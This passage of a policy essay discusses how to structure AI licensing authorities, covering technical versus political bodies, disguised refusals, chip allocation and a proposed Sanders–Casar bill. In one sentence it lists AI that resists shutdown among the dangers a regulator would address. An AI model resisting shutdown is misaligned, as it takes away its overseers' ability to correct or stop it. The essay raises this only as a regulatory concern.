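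This helps the case for openness, but openness isn't enough. China openly requires chatbots to uphold socialist values, and being able to read that rule doesn't help a separatist publisher. Open judgement protects people when they can vote out the officials responsible, challenge them in court or take their project elsewhere. A worldwide authority has no electorate, and its applicants can't go elsewhere. A broad mandate is therefore much easier to defend for a national regulator than for an international one.

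When officials have to disguise a political judgement as a safety concern, the people they rule against still have some protection. An inspector who dislikes the archive but may cite only catastrophic risk has to claim that such a risk exists, and a tribunal may reject the claim. Under a broad mandate, the inspector could cite social stability and win.

### Two bodies and one set of chips

One compromise would let a technical body rule only on catastrophic risk and leave everything else to a political body that decides in public and answers to voters. Politicians would also set the acceptable level of risk, as one number that applied to all projects, including their allies'. The publisher's model would pass the technical review. If a government still wanted to protect its translators, a minister would have to say so and defend the decision.

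No proposal discussed here has quite this structure. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, also separates experts from politicians, but it gives the decisions to a cabinet-level agency and lets the expert board only advise. Advanced AI development would pause until the agency had established safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office. The agency's listed tasks concern dangers such as unauthorized cyberattacks and AI that resists shutdown, so the bill is much narrower than Sanders's data centre moratorium. But the agency's head would be a member of the president's cabinet, which could make it easier for a president to press for a particular finding.

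The split gives politicians a reason to disguise political refusals as technical ones. Openly banning a book of eyewitness testimony would embarrass them, but they could privately press the technical director for a refusal that looks scientific. To resist that pressure, the technical body would need fixed terms for its leaders and money that politicians couldn't cut. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest funding a licensing agency through applicants' fees, as the US Food and Drug Administration partly does. That would make it less dependent on ministers but more dependent on the companies it reviews. The technical body should also send the political one only its verdict, because politicians who received the training data would soon find things in it to object to.

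If the political body can switch off a data centre, it can delay any project until the technical staff cooperate, or until the applicant offers a concession that no official has to defend in public. So only the technical body should be able to stop chips from running. Politicians could still pursue their other aims through taxes, employment law and the courts, which usually apply to whole industries and leave a record.

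A chip shortage would give the political body another way to block projects, since a project can pass its safety review and still get no hardware. Governments could let politicians allocate most of the limited supply but reserve some for a lottery open to every project that had passed, so that a project's opinions wouldn't affect its chance of getting those chips. If 100,000 new chips were available, a 10% reserve would supply 156 projects the size of the publisher's, though many others would still get none.

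This arrangement might hold within one country with independent courts, but it looks much weaker internationally, because the same governments would probably appoint both bodies. It would be better to have no international political body and leave the other decisions to national law, so that a government's view of translators applied only at home. But a government that controls the supply of chips can also impose its views on other countries. Sanders's moratorium bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws on product approval, jobs, wealth-sharing and the environment. A treaty could forbid members to withhold chips on such grounds, but governments that see chips as their best means of influencing the AI industry would be reluctant to sign.
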